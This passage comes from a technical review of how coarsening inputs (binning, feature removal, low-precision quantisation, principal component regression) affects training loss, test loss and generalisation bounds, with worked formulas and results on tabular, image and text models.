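| Deciles, coded 0 to 9 | 8.25 | 99 |
| Deciles, coded from 0 to 1 | 0.102 | 1.2 |

In a linear model, the speed of plain gradient descent is proportional to these variances, as long as the step size is small enough for training to stay stable. The second row matters because Ibias and colleagues scaled each raw feature by its minimum and maximum, so a few extreme measurements can squeeze all the others into a narrow range. Deciles and median cuts undo this by giving every feature the same variance, which makes them a partial form of whitening. Other codings can reduce the variance. For example, *Boosting Verified Training for Robust Image Classifications via Abstraction* (2023) derives a smaller variance for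 images after replacing their pixel values with intervals.

Binning features can also weaken the correlations between them. If two features have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.95, splitting each into two bins at its median reduces the correlation to 0.80. The variance of their sum falls from 39 times the variance of their difference to 9 times, so the model learns the difference relatively sooner. But some of that difference is now rounding error from values near the median.

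Binning also changes how similar two examples are, because it removes some differences between values and exaggerates others. When gradient descent adjusts the prediction for one example, it also adjusts the predictions for similar examples, so binning changes which examples affect each other during training.

RMSprop, the optimiser in the 2024 study, would reduce the effect of scale but not remove it. It divides each weight's gradient by the recent size of that gradient, so multiplying a feature by ten leaves the steps in its weight about the same size. Each step then changes the output ten times as much, compared with 100 times under plain gradient descent. The similarity theorem does not strictly apply to RMSprop, because RMSprop scales each weight's gradient separately.

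A reasonable hypothesis for the 2024 result is therefore that all the networks trained for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data), and those with coarsened inputs fitted the training data more closely in that time, including more of its noise. If so, the raw-input network would have done the same if it had trained for longer.

Nobody has tested this hypothesis, and Ibias and colleagues do not report the learning rate, training length or bin codes. The hypothesis is most plausible for deciles coded 0 to 9 and for raw features with extreme values. It is weak if the deciles were coded from 0 to 1 and the raw features were evenly spread. Comparing the networks at the same training loss would help test it. If a gap in test loss remained, that would mean coarsening had also changed what the networks learned, as whitening did in the experiments on fully connected networks.

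### Sparse features can overfit

The features a network learns can also make it generalise badly. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, compare two ways of training fully connected networks. With large starting weights, the units in the first layer barely change, which researchers call *lazy* training. With small starting weights, the units adapt to the data, and many end up responding to the same few directions, forming what the group calls sparse features.

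Each rectified linear unit puts a kink in the network's output. If the true function is smooth, a network with a few sharp kinks can fit every training point and still be wrong in between. For a very smooth function on a sphere in five dimensions, the group predicts that ten times as much data will divide the test error by about 56 with learned features and by about 316 with lazy training. These predictions come from approximate arguments rather than a full proof, but simulations matched them. When the function is rough, test error falls at the same rate with both kinds of training as data is added.

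On three standard image datasets, lazy training also gave fully connected networks a lower test error. The lazily trained networks' outputs changed less under small deformations of the images, which is desirable because such deformations don't alter what a picture shows. Learned features still help when the answer depends on only a few inputs, and they generally help convolutional networks.

The 2024 network was fully connected and could have had this problem, but that would not obviously explain the effect of coarsening. In the theory, both kinds of network fit the training data perfectly, so sparse features could raise the test loss but would not explain a lower training loss. Coding deciles from 0 to 9 might even reduce the problem, because multiplying the inputs by ten has the same effect on the network's initial outputs as multiplying the first layer's starting weights by ten, and larger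 starting weights favour lazy training.

### Low precision can slow learning down

Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025) found the opposite effect on training speed in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, which studies a linear model whose inputs and weights are both rounded to a few levels, as on low-power hardware. They drew the inputs from a standard normal distribution and rounded them to 7, 15 or 31 levels between −1 and 1. The error on new data fell more slowly than with unrounded inputs and settled at a higher level. With 7 levels, it sometimes rose for a while before falling again.

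The slower learning probably comes partly from the smaller scale of the inputs. In a simpler version of the equations, with unrounded weights and no weight penalty, learning speed is proportional to the variance of the rounded inputs. Limiting the inputs to between −1 and 1 and rounding them to 7 levels reduces their variance from 1 to about 0.53, so the model would learn at about half the speed. Deciles coded 0 to 9 would have a larger variance than the raw inputs in the 2024 study, so by the same reasoning the model would learn faster.

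The analysis can't reproduce the 2024 pattern, because its model uses each example only once and so never fits a fixed training set. But if the labels are an exact linear function of independent, normally distributed inputs, the simpler equations give, for any centred coding, a floor that the error can't go below however long training lasts. With raw inputs, the floor is zero. With very small steps, a linear model given only median cuts leaves 36% of the variance in the labels unexplained, and one given deciles leaves 6%.

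## When does a coarser input generalise better than the raw one?

A coarser input generalises better when the estimation error from including the discarded part would outweigh its benefit in predicting the label. In Turgeman and Tirer's example, the discarded dimensions held no information about the class, but discarding features can also help when they do hold some.

### A model with removable features

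Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025), in *Data coarse graining can improve model performance*, calculate the effect exactly for a simple case. The inputs are independent, normally distributed features with equal variance, and the label is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The group removes some features before training and fits a linear regression to the rest. Four quantities determine how well it does:

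- $\gamma$, the number of features per training example before any removal
- $q$, the fraction of features kept
- $S$, the signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the variance in the labels that all the features together account for
- $\eta$, the fraction of that signal kept

Nguyen and colleagues measure *risk*, the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the true average label for the original input. New labels also contain noise, so the test loss is the risk plus the noise variance.

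Take the noise variance as the unit, and suppose there are fewer kept features than examples and no penalty on the weights. For large datasets, the risk is then

$$R=\underbrace{(1-\eta)S}_{\text{missing signal}}+\underbrace{\bigl(1+(1-\eta)S\bigr)\frac{q\gamma}{1-q\gamma}}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The first term is the signal that the removed features carried. The second is the error from estimating the remaining weights. The missing signal adds to this error because it acts as noise in the labels. A third term, bias, is zero here and appears only when the kept features outnumber the examples.

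Removing features loses more of the signal but lowers $q\gamma$, the number of features per example, and the variance is very sensitive to $q\gamma$. At $q\gamma = 0.75$, the variance is 3 times the noise variance. The earlier binning example would have given 0.75 times the noise variance, because it tested the model on the training inputs with new labels, whereas here the test inputs are new too.

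### Removing half the features

Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio is 4 and we start with 0.75 features per example. If the features' true weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the weakest half of them carry only an eighth of the signal, because a feature's share depends on its squared weight.

The training loss comes from a formula in Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, a study of a closely related model. In the present notation, the two losses are

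$$\text{training loss}=\bigl(1+(1-\eta)S\bigr)(1-q\gamma),\qquad \text{test loss}=\frac{1+(1-\eta)S}{1-q\gamma}.$$

| Features removed | Signal kept | Missing signal | Variance | Risk | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Weakest half | 87.5% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.94 | 2.4 |
| Random half | 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.88 | 4.8 |
| Strongest half | 12.5% | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 2.81 | 7.2 |

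Removing the weakest half cuts the risk by more than half, even though it destroys a quarter of the information the features hold about the label (0.20 of 0.80 nats). Removing the strongest half gives a risk of 6.2, which is worse than the risk of 4 from ignoring the features and always predicting the average label. Nguyen and colleagues simulated this setting with 900 features and 1,200 examples, and the results agreed well with their formula.

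In this example, removing half the features lowers the risk if they carry less than 37.5% of the signal. A random half carries about 50%, so removing it raises the risk. More generally, the formula implies that random removal lowers the risk only when the full model's risk, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, is higher than $S$, the risk of always predicting the average. To improve a model that does better than predicting the average, you have to know something about which features matter.

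The training loss rises in all three cases, so none of them reproduces the 2024 pattern. This follows from the proposition about function classes, since a regression on all the features can give some of them a weight of zero. Removing features can raise or lower the test loss, but it can't lower the training loss of a fully trained, unpenalised regression.

### How much of this could regularisation do?

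The full model did badly partly because nothing restrained its weights. A ridge penalty can reduce its variance without removing any features. Nguyen and colleagues derive the penalty strength that minimises the risk,

$$\lambda^*=\frac{q\gamma\,\bigl(1+(1-\eta)S\bigr)}{\eta S}.$$

The best penalty is stronger when there are more features per training example, more noise or less signal. The table uses their formula to calculate the risk under this penalty for the same example.

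| Features removed | Risk, no penalty | Risk, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.15 |
| Weakest 30% | 1.33 | 0.90 |
| Weakest half | 1.4 | 1.16 |
| Random half | 3.8 | 2.84 |
| Strongest half | 6.2 | 3.89 |

With all the features, the penalty lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.15. Removing the weakest 30% of features as well lowers it to 0.90, close to the lowest value possible in this example, so most of the gain doesn't require coarsening. Removing weak features without a penalty lowers the risk to about 1.28 at best, so a well-chosen penalty on the full model does better than well-chosen removal alone.

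Removing the weakest half no longer helps once both models have their best penalty. It looked very useful in the first comparison because it regularised the model, which a penalty could also have done. Anyone who reports that coarsening improved a model should therefore check that the raw-input model was properly regularised.

The remaining improvement, from 1.15 to 0.90, comes from removal itself, which uses knowledge of which features are weak, whereas the penalty treats all features alike. The training loss still rises, from 0.47 to 0.65, whereas in the 2024 pattern it falls.

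### The peak at one feature per example

The variance term grows without limit as the number of kept features approaches the number of examples. When the two numbers are equal, a regression has just enough weights to fit every training label exactly. Usually only one set of weights does this, and it can include huge values that fit the noise.

With still more features, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, which becomes less extreme as the choice widens. The risk is then

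$$R=(1-\eta)S+\frac{1+(1-\eta)S}{q\gamma-1}+\eta S\left(1-\frac{1}{q\gamma}\right).$$

The last term is the bias, which arises because the examples no longer determine every weight. As features are added, the test loss can therefore fall, rise to a peak and fall again, a pattern known as *double descent*. When all the features are kept and the signal-to-noise ratio is 4, the risk is 3.0 at 0.75 features per example, 20.2 at 1.05 and 3.3 at 1.5. Adding data can also raise the risk. For a model with 1,500 features, going from 1,000 examples to about 1,430 would raise it from 3.3 to 20.

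Van Campenhout found that Hughes's curves compared a different set of problems at each point, and some analyses of double descent have the same weakness. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, notes that most of an influential earlier analysis of linear regression also varied the problem. Bach proves that the double-descent curve appears even when the problem is fixed and only the number of random projections of the inputs changes.

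The peak can badly distort a comparison between raw and coarsened inputs, because removing features may move a model towards the peak or away from it. The table gives an example of each, again with a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.

| Features per example | Features removed | Risk without penalty: before → after | Risk with best penalty: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Random half | 20.2 → 5.3 | 1.6 → 3.0 |
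| 1.5 | Weakest 30% | 3.3 → 22.5 | 2.2 → 1.8 |

In the first row, discarding features at random seems to cut the risk to about a quarter, but with the best penalty it nearly doubles the risk. In the second, a sensible removal appears to raise the risk sharply because it leaves 1.05 features per example. Nguyen and colleagues found that the best penalty removes the double descent peak completely. With that penalty, removing weak features up to an intermediate level still gave the lowest risk, so the benefit of removal doesn't depend on double descent.

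The number of bins can have the same effect. In a linear regression on 166 Sonar training examples, one-hot coding gives 61 independent weights with two bins per feature, 181 with four and 541 with ten. Four bins would put the model close to the peak, so they could look much worse than two or ten for reasons unrelated to how much information the bins preserve.

### Binning is different from removal

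Ordinal binning keeps every feature but makes its values less precise. If the model has one weight per feature, the formulas for the two losses still apply approximately, with $q$ equal to 1 and $\eta$ below 1. The table gives the results for a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 and 0.75 features per example, using the earlier figures for how much signal a linear model loses when normally distributed features are binned.

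| Input | Signal kept | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 100% | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Deciles | 94% | 0.31 | 5.0 |
| One cut at the median | 64% | 0.61 | 9.8 |

Binning raises both losses by the same factor, because the lost signal acts as extra noise in the labels and the number of weights stays the same. Binning does not reduce the variance, whereas removing features would.

Binning can also lower both losses. Suppose the label depends only on which side of its median each feature falls. A linear model then captures only about 64% of the signal from the raw inputs, but all of it from inputs split at the median. Splitting lowers the training loss from about 0.61 to 0.25 and the test loss from about 9.8 to 4.0.

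In this linear model, changing the available signal moves both losses in the same direction. Coarsening can therefore lower the training loss and raise the test loss only if it also does something else, such as adding weights through one-hot coding. This is evidence against explaining the 2024 result by lost information alone, but only for models like this one.

The model differs greatly from the 2024 network. It is linear and fully trained, and its features are independent, whereas real features are often correlated. If two features are nearly copies of each other, you can drop either one and lose almost nothing, however strongly it predicts the label. Nguyen and colleagues leave correlated features and non-linear models to future work. They also assume that each feature's relevance is known. In practice, someone has to estimate it, and estimating it from the training labels can bring back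 the overfitting caused by label-fitted coarsening.

### Keeping the directions that vary most

*Principal component regression* finds the directions in which the inputs vary most, called principal components, and fits a regression to the first few. It chooses these components without using the labels. Keeping only these components coarsens the inputs, because many inputs can share the same values on them.

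Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024), in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, analyse data in which a few hidden variables (ten in their main simulation) determine the label and also produce many more noisy features. Ordinary regression on all the features has the double-descent peak, but principal component regression removes it. They warn that keeping too many components increases the variance. Huang, Hogg and Villar also show that principal component regression can avoid the peak for some kinds of data.

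These results depend on the label being related to the directions in which the input varies most. The two features in the discussion of gradient descent have a correlation of 0.98, and their sum varies much more than their difference. Keeping one component therefore preserves the sum and discards the difference, which works well if the label depends on the sum but removes all the signal if it depends on the difference.

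The components also have to be estimated. Njaradi and colleagues study the case where they are estimated from a separate, unlabelled dataset. In the simplest version, one direction has variance $v$ and all the others have variance 1. With as many unlabelled examples as features, the estimated first component is useless unless $v$ is above 2. At $v=3$, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one is 0.5, so half of any signal along the true direction is lost.

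How many components to keep therefore depends on both datasets. When the label follows the high-variance direction, Njaradi and colleagues find that it is best to keep:

- nearly all the components when both kinds of data are scarce, because the leading ones are unreliable
- only a few when unlabelled data are plentiful and labelled data are scarce
- nearly all again when labelled data are plentiful, because the model can estimate the extra weights well

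The noisier the labels, the fewer components are worth keeping. The group saw broadly similar behaviour in trained networks, including language models. Their theory also agrees with the worked example that when labelled examples outnumber features, keeping every component gives the lowest training loss, regardless of its effect on test loss.

### Does compression guarantee a small gap?

The *information bottleneck* is a more general argument for coarsening. It looks for a representation $Z$ of the input $X$ that keeps as much information as possible about the label $Y$ and as little as possible about everything else. One way to write this is to minimise

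$$I(X;Z)-\beta I(Z;Y),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the label matters. *Compression* here means a low $I(X;Z)$. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) applied the idea to neural networks and concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization".

#### Counting the possible functions

The simplest supporting argument counts functions. If $Z$ distinguishes about $2^{I(X;Z)}$ groups of inputs, with the information in bits, there are $2^{2^{I(X;Z)}}$ ways to give each group a yes-or-no label. Standard learning theory limits the generalisation gap using the logarithm of the number of possible functions. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, give the resulting bound on the gap in error rate as

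$$\sqrt{\frac{2^{I(X;Z)}+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which should hold with probability $1-\delta$ for $n$ training examples.

The counting argument is rigorous for a coarsening with a known number of cells, as long as nobody used the training data to choose them. With one fixed cut per feature, the accelerometer data have 16 cells and therefore $2^{16}$ possible yes-or-no functions. If all 102,000 examples were used for training, then with 95% probability the error rate on new data would be at most 0.8 percentage points above the training error rate, whichever function the network learned. If the labels were used to choose each cut from a fixed list of 1,000 candidates, this limit would rise only to 1.4 points.

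With ten bins per feature there are 10,000 cells, and the limit is 18 points. For Sonar, with $2^{60}$ cells, the formula gives a number far above 100%, so it sets no limit.

#### Why a few bits may not be enough

The argument becomes weaker if we replace the number of cells with an amount of information. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, prove that some inputs with only 2 bits of entropy need as many as $2^{100}$ examples to learn to within an error of 1%. In their construction, one value is very common, and a vast number of rare values share the remaining probability. The entropy is low because the common value occurs so often, but reaching a 1% error requires getting rare values right, and most of them never appear in training.

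When a representation is learned from the training data, low information alone doesn't guarantee a small gap between training and test loss. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues describe a one-bit code that maps each training example to that example's label, as target encoding does when each category occurs only once.

Galloway and colleagues tested the simple bound on thousands of models equivalent to infinitely wide networks, using pairs of classes from five image datasets. The bound should have held for about 95% of the models. It held for all of them on two datasets and for 94% to 95% on a third, but for only 59% to 68% on CIFAR-10 and 27% to 45% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Because training shaped the representations, the argument about learned codes gives a good reason not to expect the bound to hold.

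#### Later bounds

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, prove a bound that allows for learned representations. For a representation fixed independently of the training data, the gap is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z\mid Y)+1}{n}},$$

where $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ is the information that $Z$ keeps about the input beyond what the label already gives. For a learned representation, they add the information that the *encoder*, the function that produces $Z$, contains about the training set. The label-copying code has a large amount of this second kind of information. So does a coarsening with many label-fitted codes, whereas a coarsening fixed in advance has none.

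They also trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10. An estimate combining both kinds of information had a correlation of 0.85 with the generalisation gap in loss, compared with 0.72 for the best estimate of compression alone. When they correlated ranks instead of values, the difference almost disappeared, at 0.86 against 0.85.

The formula for a fixed representation leaves out factors that can be very large, so moving the information out of the exponent may improve the bound less than it seems to. Suppose the labels are coin flips and a fixed coarsening has $2^{60}$ equally likely cells. A million training examples would almost certainly all fall in different cells, so a flexible model could memorise them and still be wrong on half of all new examples. The gap between training and test error would then be about 0.5, while the square root in the formula would be only about 0.008, so the omitted factors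 would have to account for a roughly 64-fold difference. The bound describes how the gap shrinks as data are added to a fixed problem, but it doesn't show that 60 bits are few enough for a particular dataset.

Evidence from trained networks is mixed too. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) found that more compressed representations generalised worse in some settings. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) compared about 500 networks and found that low mutual information did not reliably mean that examples of the same class clustered tightly. Adding noise to a representation can lower its mutual information without bringing the examples of a class closer together. The relationship between the two measures reversed under different training settings, and Adilova and colleagues advise caution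 about predicting generalisation from either one alone.

In *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025) go further and say that bounds based on mutual information, including the one by Kawaguchi and colleagues, give no useful limit in most reasonable settings. They replace mutual information with *description length*, the number of bits needed to write down the representations of a training set and an equally large test set together. The description must treat examples with the same label interchangeably, so it can't depend on which ones were used in training.

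This handles the label-copying code correctly. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the code gives 1 to positive training examples and 0 to everything else, including all new examples. The description must then specify which half of the positives have 1s, which takes about one bit per training example. The bound grows with the description length divided by the number of training examples, so it gives almost no guarantee here. If the code also gave 1 to new positive examples, the labels would determine every code and the description would need no extra bits.

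## How do coarsened inputs fare in current networks?

Recent experiments on tables of numbers show how coarsening affects test results, but they can't confirm the 2024 pattern because they don't report training losses. Most also tune each network on validation data, which should suppress much of the extra overfitting an untuned network would show.

They are still useful because some of them separate the amount and the form of the information the network receives, which changed together in the 2024 study.

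### Splitting one number into several

*Piecewise-linear encoding* divides a feature into bins but keeps its exact value. Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko (2022), in *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning*, proposed it as a continuous alternative to one-hot coding. If bin $t$ runs from $b_{t-1}$ to $b_t$, its entry for a value $x$ is

$$e_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x<b_{t-1},\\[2pt] \dfrac{x-b_{t-1}}{b_t-b_{t-1}} & \text{if } b_{t-1}\le x<b_t,\\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } x\ge b_t.\end{cases}$$

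The table shows several codings of the value 43, using ten equal bins between 0 and 100.

| Coding | What the network receives | Keeps the exact value? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, rescaled | 0.43 | Yes |
| Ordinal | 4 | No |
| One-hot | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | No |
| Thermometer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | No |
| Piecewise-linear | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes |

Adding up the piecewise-linear entries and multiplying by ten gives 43 again. A linear model can turn these entries into a connected line that changes slope at each cut-point, instead of the steps it gets from one-hot or thermometer coding.

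Thermometer and piecewise-linear coding differ only in the entry for the bin that contains the value, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much a network gains from knowing the value's position within that bin. Gorishniy and colleagues made this comparison with a plain fully connected network on eight datasets, averaging over 15 random seeds. The table shows their test results with bins cut at quantiles.

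| Dataset | Measure | Raw | Thermometer | Piecewise-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture | Accuracy | 63.2% | 65.2% | 65.3% |
| Churn | Accuracy | 85.6% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Adult | Accuracy | 85.4% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Otto | Accuracy | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| Higgs | Accuracy | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| California housing | Error | 0.495 | 0.462 | 0.464 |
| House | Error | 3.204 | 3.200 | 3.163 |
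| Facebook | Error | 5.686 | 5.748 | 5.766 |

Thermometer coding clearly beat raw inputs on Gesture, Adult and California housing, but piecewise-linear coding did about as well on all three. The gain therefore seems to come from splitting the feature into several inputs rather than from discarding information. The discarded detail mattered a lot only on Churn, where accuracy fell to 81.5%, compared with 79% for always guessing the more common class. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the group tuned each version separately and the number of bins may differ.

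Feature scale alone could matter even more. On the Facebook data, standardising the features cut the raw-input network's error from 13.1 to 5.9.

Later work has mostly kept the exact value too. *Improving Deep Tabular Learning* (2025) gives each quantile bin its own learned list of numbers, then interpolates within the bin so that close values get similar codes. *From Uniform to Learned Knots* (Kumar, Thielmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of preparing numbers on 25 datasets with three kinds of network. Piecewise-linear coding had the best average test score on classification for each kind of network.

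The regression results were less consistent. Several codings used B-splines, which are smooth, overlapping curves. The network receives the height of each curve at a given value, and the exact value can still be recovered from those heights. With one B-spline coding, going from 7 to 30 inputs per feature lowered a plain network's average test error from 0.249 to 0.228. With another, the same change raised the error of a transformer designed for tables from 0.245 to 0.303. That transformer's error was 0.247 when the numbers were only standardised. Changing the form of the inputs can therefore raise test error by almost a quarter without any coarsening.

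### Learning where to cut

Some applications have to coarsen their inputs. A battery-powered sensor in a forest, for example, may be able to send only a few bytes an hour, so each reading has to fit into very few bits. In *Trainable Bitwise Soft Quantization for Input Feature Compression*, Schrödter, Stenkamp and colleagues (2026) let the network learn the cut-points for this kind of compression.

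With $n$ bits per feature there are $2^n$ bins and $2^n-1$ cut-points. Gradient descent can't move a hard cut-point, because a small shift usually leaves every output unchanged. During training, the group therefore replaces each cut at $a$ with a soft step,

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-a)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ starts at 1 and shrinks to 0.001 or less, making the step steeper. After training, hard cuts replace it. The network receives one entry per cut-point, as in thermometer coding. This is label-fitted coarsening, because training adjusts the cut-points to reduce the loss.

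The group tested the method on six regression datasets with 6,497 to 40,768 examples each. They tuned each version by cross-validation, then averaged the test loss (mean squared error) over ten random splits.

| Dataset | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | Raw (32 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.290 | 0.210 | 0.185 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.171 | 0.169 | 0.186 |
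| Fried (artificial) | 0.137 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| Superconductors | 0.088 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.084 |
| CPU activity | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| Sulfur | 0.350 | 0.264 | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0.096 | 0.092 |
| Wine quality | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.524 | 0.547 | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.559 | 0.545 |

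Coarsening inputs to two bits raised the test loss on every dataset and almost quadrupled it on Sulfur. With four or more bits, coarsened inputs often did slightly better than raw ones.

Schrödter and colleagues attribute the improvements to coarsening regularising the network. That is possible, but the test losses alone can't establish it. The training loss should have risen if coarsening regularised the network, and fallen if the extra inputs made the data easier to fit.

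Their other comparisons favour the second explanation for California housing. With fixed quantile cuts at 7 bits, the test loss was 0.192 when each feature entered as a single number and 0.171 with thermometer coding. Both versions have the same bins and carry the same information, yet only the thermometer version beat the raw inputs. The effect of the coding was far larger on the CPU data with 4 bits, where the loss was 0.120 with single numbers and 0.025 with thermometer coding. (On that dataset, some single-number codings with other cut-points did beat raw inputs, so coding can't be the whole story.)

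The group concludes that inputs can shrink by a factor of 5 to 16 without significant loss of performance. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because they call two results significantly different only if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, and with ten splits the intervals are wide. On Sulfur, 4-bit inputs count as causing no significant loss even though the average error was 72% higher. By the same standard, none of the improvements over raw inputs is clearly significant either.

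Finer bins can also raise test loss, which on the superconductor data was lowest at 4 bits and highest at 8. With 81 features and 255 cut-points each, the 8-bit network has 20,655 inputs, more than its roughly 19,100 training examples. The group suspects numerical instability, but the added variance from so many inputs could also explain the higher loss.

### Foundation models for tables

The strongest recent models for tables don't train on the user's data in the ordinary way. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a transformer trained in advance on synthetic tables. It takes the user's labelled training rows and unlabelled test rows together and predicts the missing labels without adjusting any weights. Because gradient descent isn't run on the user's table, there is no training loss to compare with the 2024 study, and binning can't change how fast the model fits the table.

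TabPFN-3 rescales each number and passes it through learned weights, without binning. Its successor, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), adds two codings. One multiplies the value by a set of learned frequencies and takes sines and cosines, which makes small differences easier to detect. The other is the value's rank among the training rows, which stays the same if a feature is replaced with its logarithm. To speed up repeated predictions, the model stores a bucketed version of these ranks, which coarsens them. But it still receives the standardised value alongside both codings, so it keeps the exact magnitude.

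In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) binned numeric inputs before passing them to a tabular foundation model. They used 13 datasets of 748 to 1,538 examples, with 30 train-test splits for each. They tested bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of examples, and calculated the cut-points from the training rows alone.

Binning usually made test results worse for both TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. In classification, it lowered macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives every class equal weight, by a median of about 0.9 points for TabPFN-3 and 1.0 for TabICLv2. In regression, the median error rose by 6.7% and 7.4%, respectively. Binning helped in only 3 of 28 classification comparisons and in none of the 20 regression ones. Rescaling the numbers or taking logarithms had a median effect of almost zero.

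The drop in test performance varied widely between datasets. This table gives the share of test-label variance that TabPFN-3 accounted for on two of the datasets.

| Input | Airfoil noise | Fish toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 97.8% | 64.7% |
| Bins with equal numbers of examples | 90.7% | 63.8% |
| Bins of equal width | 73.7% | 62.0% |

Five measurements almost completely determine how much noise an airfoil makes, so erasing small differences in their values makes predictions much worse. In the fish data, even the raw inputs leave about a third of the variance unexplained, so a little more imprecision hardly matters, as the binning formula for linear models would suggest.

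Better models did not recover the detail lost to binning. On the airfoil data, the five model versions that Wu and colleagues tested had errors of 1.01 to 1.13 with raw inputs and 2.10 to 2.19 with equally filled bins. But binning sometimes helped weaker models. On the Anneal dataset, equally filled bins raised the first TabPFN's accuracy from 97.1% to 97.6%, while TabPFN-3 stayed at 99.7%.

Lost information may not be the only reason for the decline. Wu and colleagues note that binned columns may also look unlike the tables these models were trained on.

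### Images

Coarsening an image pixel by pixel almost never creates collisions. A 20-by-20-pixel image reduced to black and white can still fall into any of $2^{400}$ cells, or about $10^{120}$. Reducing the number of grey levels therefore does little to stop a network from memorising its training images.

Lower resolution works more like removing features. Averaging each block of four pixels cuts the variance of independent pixel noise to a quarter, but it also erases any detail smaller than the block. Whether averaging helps depends on whether that detail is needed to predict the label. The same applies when a vision-language model merges its *visual tokens*, the lists of numbers that represent patches of a picture. Merging them may not make the model worse at recognizing a cat, but it may make small print unreadable.

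*Moving object detection from multi-depth images with an attention-enhanced CNN* (Shibukawa, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) compares training and test results directly. In some of its networks, richer inputs widened the gap between the two, the opposite of what the 2024 study found. The researchers were looking for faint icy bodies beyond Neptune. Their software shifts 32 telescope frames along a guessed path and combines them. If the guess is right, the moving object shows up as a bright spot in the middle.

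The 32-frame stack has the least noise, but it discards the differences between frames. The group also made stacks of 16, 8 and 4 frames, which restore some of that detail, and gave 11 image networks various combinations of stacks. They trained the networks on 1,966 images from one night, plus rotated and flipped copies, and tested them on 3,015 images from another night.

The richer combinations led to a much lower AUC in testing than in training for several networks. The test AUC of ResNet18, a standard image network, was 15.0% lower than its training AUC with the 32-, 16- and 8-frame stacks. The gap was 27.6% for the much larger ResNet152 with all four stacks, and the widest was 42.2%, for a small four-layer network with the 32- and 16-frame stacks. But many gaps were close to zero, and the best test result also came from a richer input. The same four-layer network classified 98.9% of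 the test images correctly with the 32- and 4-frame stacks, compared with 98.1% with the 32-frame stack alone.

The network with the 42.2% gap may have learned something peculiar to the first night, which had high clouds while the second was clear, rather than just memorising its training images. With the same two stacks, it had an AUC of 0.944 in cross-validation on images from the first night, but a gap of 42.2% means its AUC on the second night was at most 0.58. The cross-validation score could be too high, though, if rotated copies of one image fell on both sides of a split, and Shibukawa and colleagues don't say whether they prevented this.

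### Text

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A tokeniser might split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness". Tokenisation normally keeps all the information in the text, because joining the tokens gives back the original exactly. So although it replaces many characters with a few codes, it doesn't coarsen the input, and different texts don't collide.

Some preparation steps coarsen text. Converting everything to lower case makes "Polish" and "polish" the same, and some older tokenisers replace every rare word with the same "unknown" token.

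A language model predicts the next token, so changing its tokeniser changes the labels as well as the inputs. Losses per token from two different tokenisers are not comparable, because a token from one may cover much more text than a token from the other. The losses in the 2024 study were comparable because the labels stayed the same when the inputs became coarser.

For example, suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes (a byte is one plain English letter). Another has a loss of 0.6 nats per token and its tokens are single bytes. The second loss looks far lower. But on a text of 1,000 bytes, the first model makes 250 predictions with a total loss of 500 nats, while the second makes 1,000 predictions with a total loss of 600. To compare them, convert both to bits per byte:

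$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{nats per token}}{\text{bytes per token}\times\ln 2}.$$

This gives 0.72 for the first model and 0.87 for the second, so the first is better.

The generalisation gap needs the same conversion. If two models both have a training loss of 0.70 bits per byte and a test loss of 0.75, the gap is 0.139 nats per token for a model with 4-byte tokens and 0.035 for one with single-byte tokens. The model with 4-byte tokens would seem to overfit four times as much, although both predict the text equally well.

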